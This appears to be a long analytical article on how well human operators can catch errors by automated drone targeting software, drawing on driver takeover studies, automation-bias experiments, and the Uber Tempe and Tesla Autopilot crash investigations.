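Wang and Zhou also found some encouraging evidence that people can notice trouble unprompted. In 65.6 percent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system switched off. But their dataset contains only takeovers, so it cannot be used to estimate how often drivers failed to step in when they should have.

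Different things slow down noticing and judging. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers who understood the traffic situation better looked up and switched modes sooner, while their considered response depended mostly on how much mental capacity they had free. If the same holds for drones, a sharper picture would help an operator notice a bus but would not help much with the judgment that follows, especially while a second drone or a voice on the radio is competing for attention.

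ARI's longer policy paper gives a rough estimate of how long noticing and judging take together. Relying mainly on a laboratory study of drivers, ARI states that people can barely form a picture of a scene in less than about 3 seconds, and that their understanding keeps improving until about 7. (The group wants Congress to require at least five seconds before a lethal engagement.) The worked example allows 5 seconds for these two steps, which is in the middle of that range.

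### Why braking is a weak proxy for judging a target

In the example, whether the pedestrian in the doorway survives depends on the proxy used for the time the operator's four steps take. The example uses 8 seconds, about three times the average driver's 2.72. With the driver's figure instead, the whole correction takes 5.7 seconds and the pedestrian survives.

A drone operator probably needs more than 2.72 seconds. Drivers received an alarm or other request to take over in 486 of the 520 conditions that Zhang and colleagues analyzed. A drone operator can't expect such an alert when the software has misidentified a bus as a rocket launcher, because if the software had detected the error, it would not be attacking the bus.

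Drivers also react to a cue that operators lack. Wang and Zhou describe braking as a response to "looming", which is how fast the gap to the vehicle ahead is closing relative to the distance left. Looming signals danger on the road, but it doesn't help an operator recognize a wrong target, because any target looms in the camera of a diving munition.

The operator's decision is also harder than a driver's. A driver who sees two wrecked cars in the lane can tell they are an obstacle, and braking is nearly always reasonable. An operator watching video may not be able to tell whether a man beside a truck is a fighter, a mechanic or a prisoner. Braking unnecessarily loses the driver a few seconds, but aborting a strike unnecessarily may let a rocket launcher escape and fire. Armies will therefore discourage operators from aborting at every doubt, even though that would be the fastest rule and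 the safest for civilians.

A drone pilot is already looking at the screen, has a hand on the controls and has trained for the task, while many of the drivers had to put something down first. Drivers can take longer to move their arms back to the wheel than to perceive and understand the alarm. The operator may well need less than the one second that the example allows for pressing the button.

The driver studies probably overstate how long an operator takes to notice and act, and understate how long it takes to judge and decide. The understatement is probably the larger error, because identifying a target can take minutes even before an attack. But for a bus that drives into plain view, the figure from the driver studies may be close.

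### Allowing for slow operators

An average also hides the slow reactions, which are the ones that lead to deaths. Zhang and colleagues say that collision risk depends on the outliers in their results, and they warn against using their averages to set a safe time budget.

One way to include the spread is to treat the 11 seconds as the median of a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. An operator is then as likely to take at least twice the median time as to take at most half of it. With a log standard deviation of 0.4, the chance of finishing within *t* seconds is Φ(ln(*t*/11)/0.4), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is about 78 percent with the full 15 seconds and 21 percent with 8 seconds. At the break-even distance of 440 meters, the operator succeeds half the time. For 95 percent success, the error would have to be visible about 21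 seconds, or 850 meters, before impact.

The driver data give this curve some support. Individual takeover times are skewed toward long delays, as in a lognormal distribution. Zhang and colleagues also found that the average and standard deviation of takeover times rise together, with a correlation of 0.82. In the experiments Liang and colleagues tabulate, the standard deviation is between 26 and 61 percent of the average, which for a lognormal distribution corresponds to a log standard deviation of about 0.26 to 0.56. Across that range, the chance of success is roughly 70 to 90 percent with 15 seconds available and 10 to 30 percent with 8 seconds.

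Another simplification matters about as much. The curve treats all 11 seconds as varying between operators, but the link and the drone take up 3 of them, and those hardly vary. If only the operator's 8 seconds vary, the success rate rises to about 84 percent when 15 seconds are available and drops to about 12 percent when 8 seconds are available.

*The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2024) reports the same sensitivity in simulations of collision avoidance for civil drones. The results depended critically on how the remote pilot was modeled, and the paper advises testing a broad range of assumptions. A manufacturer that quotes one reaction time for its abort function has not tested such a range.

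American space regulators have required this kind of analysis for rockets, which a safety official on the ground can destroy if they stray off course. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Time delay analysis* (2012), a launch operator had to work out the average time between a rocket breaking a safety rule and the safety system being able to end the flight. The operator also had to work out how much that time could vary, including delays in the tracking equipment and variation in how quickly the official decides and reacts. The operator then used the result to set the limits beyond which the rocket may not fly. Larson, Ricketson and Wilde (2021), in *Workshop on Advisory Circular (AC) §450.108-1 Flight Abort Rule Development*, explain that the regulator has since merged its detailed abort rules into a single section that sets performance requirements.

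An army could calculate a break-even distance for each of its munitions in the same way. But the rocket official has an easier job than the drone operator, because the hard judgment comes before launch. During the flight, the official mainly has to see whether the rocket has crossed a limit, while a drone operator has to work out what the camera is showing.

### The link and the operator's attention

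Even a fast operator can correct an error only if the link works and the operator notices it. The 2 seconds allowed for noticing apply only to an operator who does notice. Zhang and colleagues point out that the published averages in the driver studies leave out drivers who never reacted, so those averages do not reflect how often people fail to react.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the link works in 90 percent of attacks and the operator notices 60 percent of errors. The chance of a successful correction is then the product of these two rates and the chance that the correction comes in time.

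| Error visible before impact | Distance from target | In time, given a link and an alert operator | Corrected overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 320 m | 21% | 12% |
| 11 seconds | 440 m | 50% | 27% |
| 15 seconds | 600 m | 78% | 42% |
| 20 seconds | 800 m | 93% | 50% |

Multiplying the three chances in this way wrongly assumes that they are independent. A jammer that threatens the command channel often ruins the video as well, so the operator is less likely to notice the error and takes longer to judge it. Suppose half of all attacks take place in clear conditions, where the link always works, and the operator notices 80 percent of errors and is in time for 90 percent of those. In the other half, under jamming, the link works 80 percent of the time, and the operator notices 40 percent of errors and is in time for 66 percent of those. The averages are the same as before, but operators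 now correct 72 percent of errors in clear conditions and only 21 percent under jamming. The overall rate is about 47 percent, slightly better than 42, but a commander who relied on it to plan an attack near a jammer would greatly overestimate how many errors operators could correct.

Care can have the opposite effect, because an operator who studies the picture closely will notice more errors but finish later. Operators may therefore find it hard to notice most errors and still act in time. Tests that measure the link, attention and reaction speed on separate days would miss both effects. To get a usable number, an army would have to plant errors in realistic attacks and count how many its operators correct before impact.

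In this calculation, operators would correct no more than 54 percent of errors even if the munition circled for an hour after the error appeared, because in the remaining cases the link is down or nobody notices. Inattention prevents far more corrections than link failure does. A perfect link would raise the limit only to 60 percent, while an operator who noticed every error would raise it to 90 percent.

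## Why operators over-trust automated target recommendations

Even with a working link and enough time, an operator may miss a mistake, or notice something odd and trust the software anyway. Psychologists have studied both failures since the 1990s, mostly with aircraft cockpits in mind.

An omission error is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, and a commission error is following a machine's wrong recommendation. Suppose targeting software labels vehicles on a drone's video and warns the operator when it detects people nearby. If the software misses a family sitting behind a truck and the operator approves the strike because no warning appeared, the operator has made an omission error. If the software labels a truck full of pipes as a rocket launcher and the operator accepts the label, the operator has made a commission error.

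Commission errors may be easier to avoid than omission errors, since a label at least tells the operator where to look. To avoid an omission error, the operator has to search the whole picture every time for something that usually isn't there. Supervisors who have only a veto are especially prone to omission errors, because a screen with no alerts gives them no reason to use it.

### Attention and rare errors

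Complacency can seem quite sensible to an operator. Checking a recommendation takes effort and nearly always confirms it, so an operator with other work to do gives more attention to the radio, the map or a second drone. On most days, operators get more done this way and nothing goes wrong.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence of how over-trusting automation harms performance. They had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

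After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. They could evidently see the failures, but missed them when they had something else to do and the machine behaved predictably.

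A drone operator who only watches one video feed is closer to the participants who only monitored, while one who also talks to a ground unit and plans the flight home is closer to those who missed failures. Even the operator with one feed probably performs worse than the participants who only monitored, because the sessions lasted half an hour and military shifts last much longer.

Errors are also harder to recognize when they are rare, because an operator needs stronger evidence before overruling more accurate software seems reasonable. Suppose the software is wrong about 1 target in 20, and the operator spots an odd detail, such as a ladder rack where the launch tubes should be, that is five times as common among wrong targets as among sound ones. The chance that this target is wrong then rises from 5 percent to about 21 percent. An operator who asks only whether the software is more likely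 right than wrong will approve the strike, even though a one-in-five chance of hitting the wrong truck is a good reason to hold fire. If the software is wrong about only 1 target in 100, the same detail raises the chance of error to just under 5 percent.

Operators may also discover few of their mistakes. A strike destroys much of the evidence about who was hit, so a wrong approval can look like a success and make the software seem more accurate to the operator than it is.

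Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a similar pattern among users of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks and ask for permission along the way. Users who repeatedly grant permission develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some of this evidence comes from programmers' own accounts, and a programmer can usually undo a bad approval. But the task resembles target review because both involve a long series of similar requests that are nearly always approved.

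Mitchell and colleagues also revive Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. An analyst who has spent a year confirming software's labels may have become worse at identifying a vehicle from raw video, the skill needed to catch a wrong label.

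### Wrong advice beside accurate gauges

Those mechanisms mainly explain omission errors. The best-known experiment on commission errors, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the design in detail.

Eighty students each flew eight flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and the map were always right.

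In six of the events, the aid gave no alert. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, or 41 percent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 percent. In six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these on average, or 65 percent. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

Commission errors were the more common kind, even though the aid had pointed to the gauge that would have exposed its mistake. This is strong evidence of bias because the students had no reason to think the aid was more accurate than the gauges. However, they also had to handle a joystick at the same time, and the only penalty for an error was a worse score.

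Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap between the groups as a warning about modern cockpits. The warning was fair for the events in which the aid failed, but over all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 and students without it to about 84. An army that counts only total correct decisions would adopt such an aid, and might be right to if all mistakes were equally serious. In targeting they are not, because overlooking a launcher and killing a family have very different consequences.

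The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing about 81 or 82 percent when it was right 94 percent of the time. They still relied on it far more than their own estimates justified, so a military that surveys its operators about their trust in the software may learn little about how they use it.

Anchoring may explain part of this over-trust. When people see an answer before forming their own, they tend to start from that answer and adjust too little. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own. If a targeting screen labels a truck as a launcher, the operator checks whether it is a launcher instead of asking what it is, and may mistake a load of pipes for launch tubes.

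Sharing responsibility with the aid may also partly explain over-trust. After the flights, Skitka asked the students whether the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly tended to make more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. These figures come from only 39 people, and some may have described the aid as responsible because they had noticed themselves following it during the flights.

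Skitka's next experiment tested whether a second person would help. Of 144 students, 48 flew alone and the rest flew in pairs, in which both members were responsible for monitoring. The pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as the people flying alone. Skitka had suspected beforehand that social loafing, the tendency to try less hard in a group, might cancel the benefit of another pair of eyes. But the second student also had up to 75 multiplication problems to solve, so the experiment says little about a colleague whose only job is to check. (Training students about the two types of error reduced commission errors but not omission errors.)

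Responsibility can spread further across a drone crew. The camera operator may assume that an analyst has confirmed the target, and the analyst may assume that the commander has other intelligence. The commander may then count the software's label and the crew's silence as two independent confirmations, even if the crew stayed silent because of the label.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, concludes that complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Alberdi (2009), who studied computer aids in health care, cautions that the word "over-reliance" suggests the person trusted the machine too much, when several other mechanisms can produce the same error. For example, telling operators to be more skeptical would not help much if they searched the picture conscientiously but missed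 a family because a bright box around a truck drew their eyes away.

### The user, the design and the organization

Operators don't choose their screens or their orders, and both affect how much they defer to automated recommendations. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the causes of automation bias into three levels. The last column of the table applies each level to a drone crew.

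| Level | Causes | CSET's case | Example on a drone crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Knowledge, experience, and trust in oneself and the system | Tesla's driver assistance | An operator assumes that software trained on tanks also recognizes tractors |
| Technical design | Overall design, interface and feedback | Airbus and Boeing cockpits | The screen shows a confident label but not the second-best guess |
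| Organization | Training, procedures and policies | The U.S. Army's Patriot and the U.S. Navy's Aegis | Commanders question every rejected target but no approved ones |

For individual users, the main danger is misjudging what a system can do. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which drivers who first used a capable automated system carried their trust in it over to other systems that might be less capable. A drone operator could make the same mistake when moving from good software to a cheaper copy, or from open steppe to a city where the same software does worse.

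System design helps explain why well-trained people still over-rely on machines. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cockpit interfaces contribute to automation bias even in pilots, who train for years. They find that Airbus's and Boeing's design philosophies carry different risks and that neither is necessarily perfect.

Their comparison of the Army and the Navy is the most useful of the three for drones, because it shows that organizations can use similar technology in very different ways. In their account, the Army was biased toward trusting the machine when it used the Patriot air-defense system, while the Navy was biased toward trusting the human when it used Aegis, its shipboard combat system, and both approaches led to deaths. So a manufacturer can test its software and screen thoroughly and still not know how far operators will defer to them, because that depends partly on the unit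 that buys them.

Kahn and colleagues also describe a case without weapons or AI. The UK Post Office relied on a faulty accounting system and wrongly prosecuted 736 of the people who ran its branches, despite substantial evidence of the fault. The Post Office did not have to decide within seconds. More time helps an operator catch an error only if the organization is willing to believe that the machine made one.

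The framework leaves out time pressure, workload, stress and task difficulty, which Kahn and colleagues acknowledge can worsen or reduce the bias. For drone crews, these may matter as much as anything in the table. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly divide the factors into human, technical and organizational, and classify the time available for review as organizational. This seems right for target review, where a commander usually decides how many targets an analyst must review per hour. Gaube and colleagues also warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

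### Random advice about whom to kill

The students in Skitka's experiments risked only a lower score, and people might defer less when lives depend on the answer. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested this with simulated drone strikes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). They showed participants images of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike, and explained that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths.

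In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. A checkmark meant enemies and a tilde meant civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence. A robot, which had introduced itself as fallible, gave its opinion. The participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed in half of the rounds, whether or not the participant was right. Participants did not learn during the task whether they had chosen correctly.

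| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 undergraduates | 423 U.S. adults |
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot disagreed with the students at random, so its opinion contained no information, and following it made their answers less accurate. Since the students were right about 72 percent of the time, the robot was wrong in about 72 percent of its disagreements. The students who followed it gave up many correct answers and corrected a smaller number of mistakes.

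The robot's physical presence and expressiveness made little difference. Students changed their answers about as often for a projected robot as for a life-sized one in the room. Online, participants deferred to an expressive humanoid in 67.9 percent of disagreements and to a plain machine that showed its answers in a text box in 65.1 percent. So politeness toward a talking robot can't explain most of the effect, and a plain label on a targeting screen might well have a similar effect.

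Participants deferred to the robot mostly when they were unsure. Students who changed their answer had rated their initial confidence at 49 percent on average, compared with 66 percent for those who kept theirs. The students who changed were no more confident afterward, so the robot had not really convinced them. When the robot agreed with participants, their confidence rose by about 16 points in both experiments, although its agreement was no more reliable than its disagreement. An operator's reported confidence in a target may therefore reflect only the software's agreement.

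More encouragingly, participants were less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be less easily swayed by bad advice to harm someone than by bad advice not to.

The main weakness of the test is that participants had no evidence to check. The symbol had gone, so they had to rely on their memory of a picture they had seen for less than a second. They also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and given that belief, deferring to it was reasonable. A drone analyst can usually rewind the video or zoom in. Skitka's students could also check, because they had accurate gauges in front of them, but they still followed most of the wrong instructions. Each experiment partly offsets the other's weakness, since this one had high imagined stakes but no evidence to check, and Skitka's had the evidence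 but low stakes.

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures and that later work should test people with relevant expertise. Students and members of the public have never trained to identify vehicles, so they may be unsure more often than an analyst, and people defer when they are unsure. On the other hand, they have not spent months using software that was right every day, an experience that would probably make them more complacent. They also have no commander to answer to for a wrongful strike or for a launcher that escaped. These differences would have opposing effects, so the 58 and 67 percent figures are evidence that the tendency exists and can be strong, but an army can't use them to predict how often its own operators would defer.

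### Distrust and experience

People also reject machines that are right. The paper *Humans and Automation* calls this disuse and names false alarms as a common cause. Designers often set an alarm without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 proposed targets have civilians nearby, and that the software warns about 90 percent of those 50 but also about 10 percent of the other 950. It gives 45 correct warnings and 95 false ones. An operator who finds that about two out of three warnings are false will soon begin to ignore them, including the correct ones.

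Distrusting the software is safer than trusting it when it recommends an attack, because doubt can spare civilians. It is not safer when the software advises against an attack, because an operator who ignores that advice may kill civilians. In air defense, operators who distrust the software may also fail to stop an attacking drone.

Sometimes a person should not override an automated system. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 fighters taking off from aircraft carriers. The U.S. Navy instructs pilots to keep their hands off the stick during the catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and a pilot's correction makes a crash more likely. Kahn argues from such cases that putting a person in the loop creates a false sense of security. The example is sound, but a catapult launch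 has one correct result, which engineers can test thousands of times. Testing a targeting system on old images cannot establish whether a particular man beside a truck is a fighter or a mechanic.

People's experience with AI affects whether they lean toward trusting or distrusting it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied this effect in national security decisions. They gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, some of whom received advice from a human or an AI that the experimenters described as more or less competent. They report that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. People with a little more knowledge showed automation bias, which leveled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well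 they understand it.

If soldiers follow the same curve, a short introductory course on AI could move recruits from mild suspicion to unearned trust. But the experiment compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI rather than training them, and people who know a lot about AI may also differ in other ways, such as education. The sample was representative of the general public, so the results may not apply to drone crews.

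Experiments with military personnel have begun to appear. A reader's comment on *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, summarizes one in which soldiers did not simply approve an algorithm's output. According to the comment, higher stakes made them more skeptical, and explanations of the output changed that. This secondhand summary gives no figures and deserves little weight, but it would fit the mild distrust that Horowitz and Kahn found at one end of their curve. Another reader asked whether the soldiers behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. That is a serious objection, since complacency develops when nobody is watching and nothing seems to go wrong.

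Defense One (2026) reported on a study of U.S. military cadets. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told the outlet that the results suggest training could reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military today. Cadets are more like working drone operators than psychology students are, but they are at the beginning of their careers and have not reviewed targets nightly for months.

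### What a human check removes from 1,000 targets

A reviewer who trusts the software too much approves wrong targets, but too little trust leads to rejecting sound ones. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong, to two reviewers. The careful reviewer catches 60 percent of the wrong targets (30) and rejects 10 percent of the sound ones (95). The deferential reviewer catches 20 percent of the wrong targets (10) and rejects 2 percent of the sound ones (19).

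| Reviewer | Wrong targets rejected | Wrong targets approved | Sound targets rejected | All targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 50 | 0 | 1,000 | 5.0% |
| Careful | 30 | 20 | 95 | 875 | 2.3% |
| Deferential | 10 | 40 | 19 | 971 | 4.1% |
| Rejects 10 percent at random | 5 | 45 | 95 | 900 | 5.0% |

The careful reviewer cuts the share of wrong targets by more than half, and the deferential one by less than a fifth. The random reviewer rejects almost as many targets as the careful one without making the approved list any more accurate. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches, and *r* the share of sound ones that they reject, the share of approved targets that are wrong is

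*e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)].

When *c* equals *r*, this equals *e*. A reviewer improves the list only by rejecting wrong targets more often than sound ones, so a high rejection rate alone is not a sign of good oversight. Gaube and colleagues similarly say that human oversight can introduce its own errors, and that good oversight means overriding wrong outputs while trusting sound ones.

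A commander may nevertheless prefer the deferential reviewer, who rejects about two sound targets for every error caught, while the careful one rejects about three. Switching to the careful reviewer catches 20 more errors but rejects 76 more sound targets, or nearly four for each extra error. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on what happens to a rejected target. If the crew can send another drone to look again, most of the 76 strikes are only delayed. If the truck will have fired its rockets by then, some of those rejections will also lead to deaths.

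The percentage also doesn't show the scale of the harm. The deferential reviewer approves 40 wrong targets, twice as many as the careful one, and several people may die in each of those strikes. Both reviewers' records would show that a person had approved every target, but a test with planted errors would reveal the difference between them.

A reviewer's 60 percent catch rate will also change if the software does. Suppose a new version makes 20 errors per 1,000 recommendations, down from 50. If the careful reviewer still caught 60 percent, only 8 wrong targets would get through, down from 20. But because errors are now rarer, checks seem less worthwhile, and an odd detail in the picture is weaker evidence of a mistake. If the catch rate therefore falls to 20 percent, 16 wrong targets get through. The software makes 60 percent fewer errors, but wrongful strikes fall by only 20 percent.

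## What accidents with automated cars show

Many new cars can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. The driver is on the loop, like a drone supervisor who has only a veto. Accidents with these cars provide evidence that experiments on students cannot, because the failures killed people, some of the drivers had months of practice, and the cars' logs record to a fraction of a second what the software had detected and when the driver reacted.

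### Tempe, second by second

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The SUV had been approaching at about 45 miles per hour. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the software's log and video of the driver's seat. The timeline comes from its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and its more technical *Vehicle Automation Report*.

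| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | None yet | None yet | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar first detects Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | The SUV comes out of a curve |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and the next lane | |
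| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second pause in braking begins |
| About 1 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | The pause ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
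| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Vasquez starts to steer, at 39 miles per hour |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected Herzberg early but never labeled her a pedestrian. It predicted that anything it labeled a vehicle or bicycle would normally continue along its lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking steadily across the road. It predicted a collision only once she was in the SUV's lane. The design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to look out for them.

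With 1.2 seconds left, avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. The software then held back its braking for one second, a pause Uber had added because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause was also meant to let the operator take over, but the car gave no alert until the pause ended. By then 0.2 seconds remained, less than the shortest average time people took to retake control in the experiments, so the alert came too late for anyone to use.

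Vasquez could respond to an alert that came in time. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert as it handed back control, and three seconds later she took over. It gave no such warning of the crash itself because it had not yet predicted a collision.

Uber had also designed the software to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision, not just to soften one. If the brakes had taken hold at once, braking at the permitted limit of 7 meters per second squared from the start of the pause would, by rough arithmetic, have cut the impact speed from 39 miles per hour to less than 20, a speed at which most pedestrians survive.

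According to the NTSB, an attentive driver could have seen Herzberg when the SUV came out of the curve, and could have stopped before hitting her by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. The NTSB put the total time to notice and react at 2 to 4 seconds and concluded that this would likely have been enough. The estimate looks cautious because it appears to subtract the 2.1 seconds that a full stop takes. The SUV needed only about 70 feet to stop, and at 44 miles per hour it covered that distance in 1.1 seconds. The last abort point was therefore a little over a second before impact, and Vasquez looked up at about that moment.

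### The operator's distraction and the company's choices

Vasquez spent 34 percent of the time that the SUV was moving on public roads looking down toward the bottom of the center console. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the SUV hit Herzberg one lap later. Streaming records show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, but it logged no input from her in the last 19 minutes. In court, her lawyers said she had been looking at work messages on a company phone on her knee while the show played on another phone, according to Newsday (2023).

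The NTSB called Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of complacency, which is consistent with the fleet having driven the same route about 50,000 times. It ruled out fatigue. Lack of training does not explain the distraction either, since Vasquez had completed a three-week course and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had rewarded her for good performance a few months earlier.

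Uber made complacency more likely by cutting the crew. Until autumn 2017, each car carried a second employee, who noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave that job to the driver as well, which let it run more cars. A second person might not have saved Herzberg, since pairs in Skitka's flight experiment missed about as many errors as people working alone. But a colleague in the car would probably have noticed that the driver was watching television.

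The company could also have caught the habit on video, because every car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. In less than a year of occasional checks, they had found 18 operators breaking the phone policy, which should have suggested a wider problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings.

Uber's decision to turn off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving probably mattered most. That braking could work even with a distracted driver. Uber turned it off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed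 perfect sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, recreated the crash with a dummy on a closed course, the standard Volvo avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Prosecutors held only Vasquez criminally responsible. Quartz's *Uber found not criminally liable in last year’s self-driving car death* reports that a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" in March 2019. That attorney had taken the case because the local office had a possible conflict of interest (KQED, 2019).

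Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer said that once Uber put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was only a matter of time. Both were right, because her inattention was serious and Uber could have predicted that some operator would eventually stop watching.

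### Tesla's Autopilot

Vasquez was paid to watch the road. Tesla's customers have the same task when they use Autopilot, and they need no special training for it. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and maintains a set speed and distance from the car ahead, but the driver must still watch for hazards.

The first fatal crash in the United States with Autopilot on happened in Williston, Florida, in May 2016. Kahn and colleagues report that the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and that the driver was watching a movie and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. The NTSB describes the cause more generally as inattention and overreliance on automation. Even Tesla's president at the time, Jon McNeill, wrote in an email in the weeks before the crash that he had missed highway exits while using Autopilot because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

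The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, later reviewed 956 crashes of Tesla cars. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) explains that it set aside 489 of them, for instance because the data were insufficient or another vehicle was at fault. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

| Crashes | What happened |
|---|---|
| 211 | The Tesla drove into a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard |
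| 145 | The car left the road in slippery conditions |
| 111 | The car left the road after the driver switched off automatic steering by accident |

Foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes involving Autopilot. NHTSA concluded that drivers were likely to trust the system because it did so much of the driving and was easy to switch on, and that its checks on the driver were too weak.

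In the 211 collisions, drivers did not use the time they had to react, much as a drone operator might miss an error with seconds left to correct it. More time might not have prevented many of these collisions. The accidental switch-offs show another way supervision can fail. A drone operator may also believe the software is tracking a target when it has stopped. But NHTSA studied crashes and did not count the trips on which drivers caught Autopilot's mistakes, so its figures can't establish how often supervision fails or whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving.

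In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks that drivers were paying attention. The recall was a software update that made warnings more prominent and could suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to do so. Drivers received written notes, which they could ignore, but no training.

Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) counts 20 crashes of the same kinds in updated cars and says that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In NHTSA's tests with the driver-facing camera covered, the update did not change how warnings started, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024)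 that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible.

Nobody has published how many crashes the update prevented, so twenty crashes among two million cars don't prove that it failed. But slow installation doesn't explain those crashes. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that almost 99 percent of the cars had the update by January 2026.

### Regulators and courts in 2026

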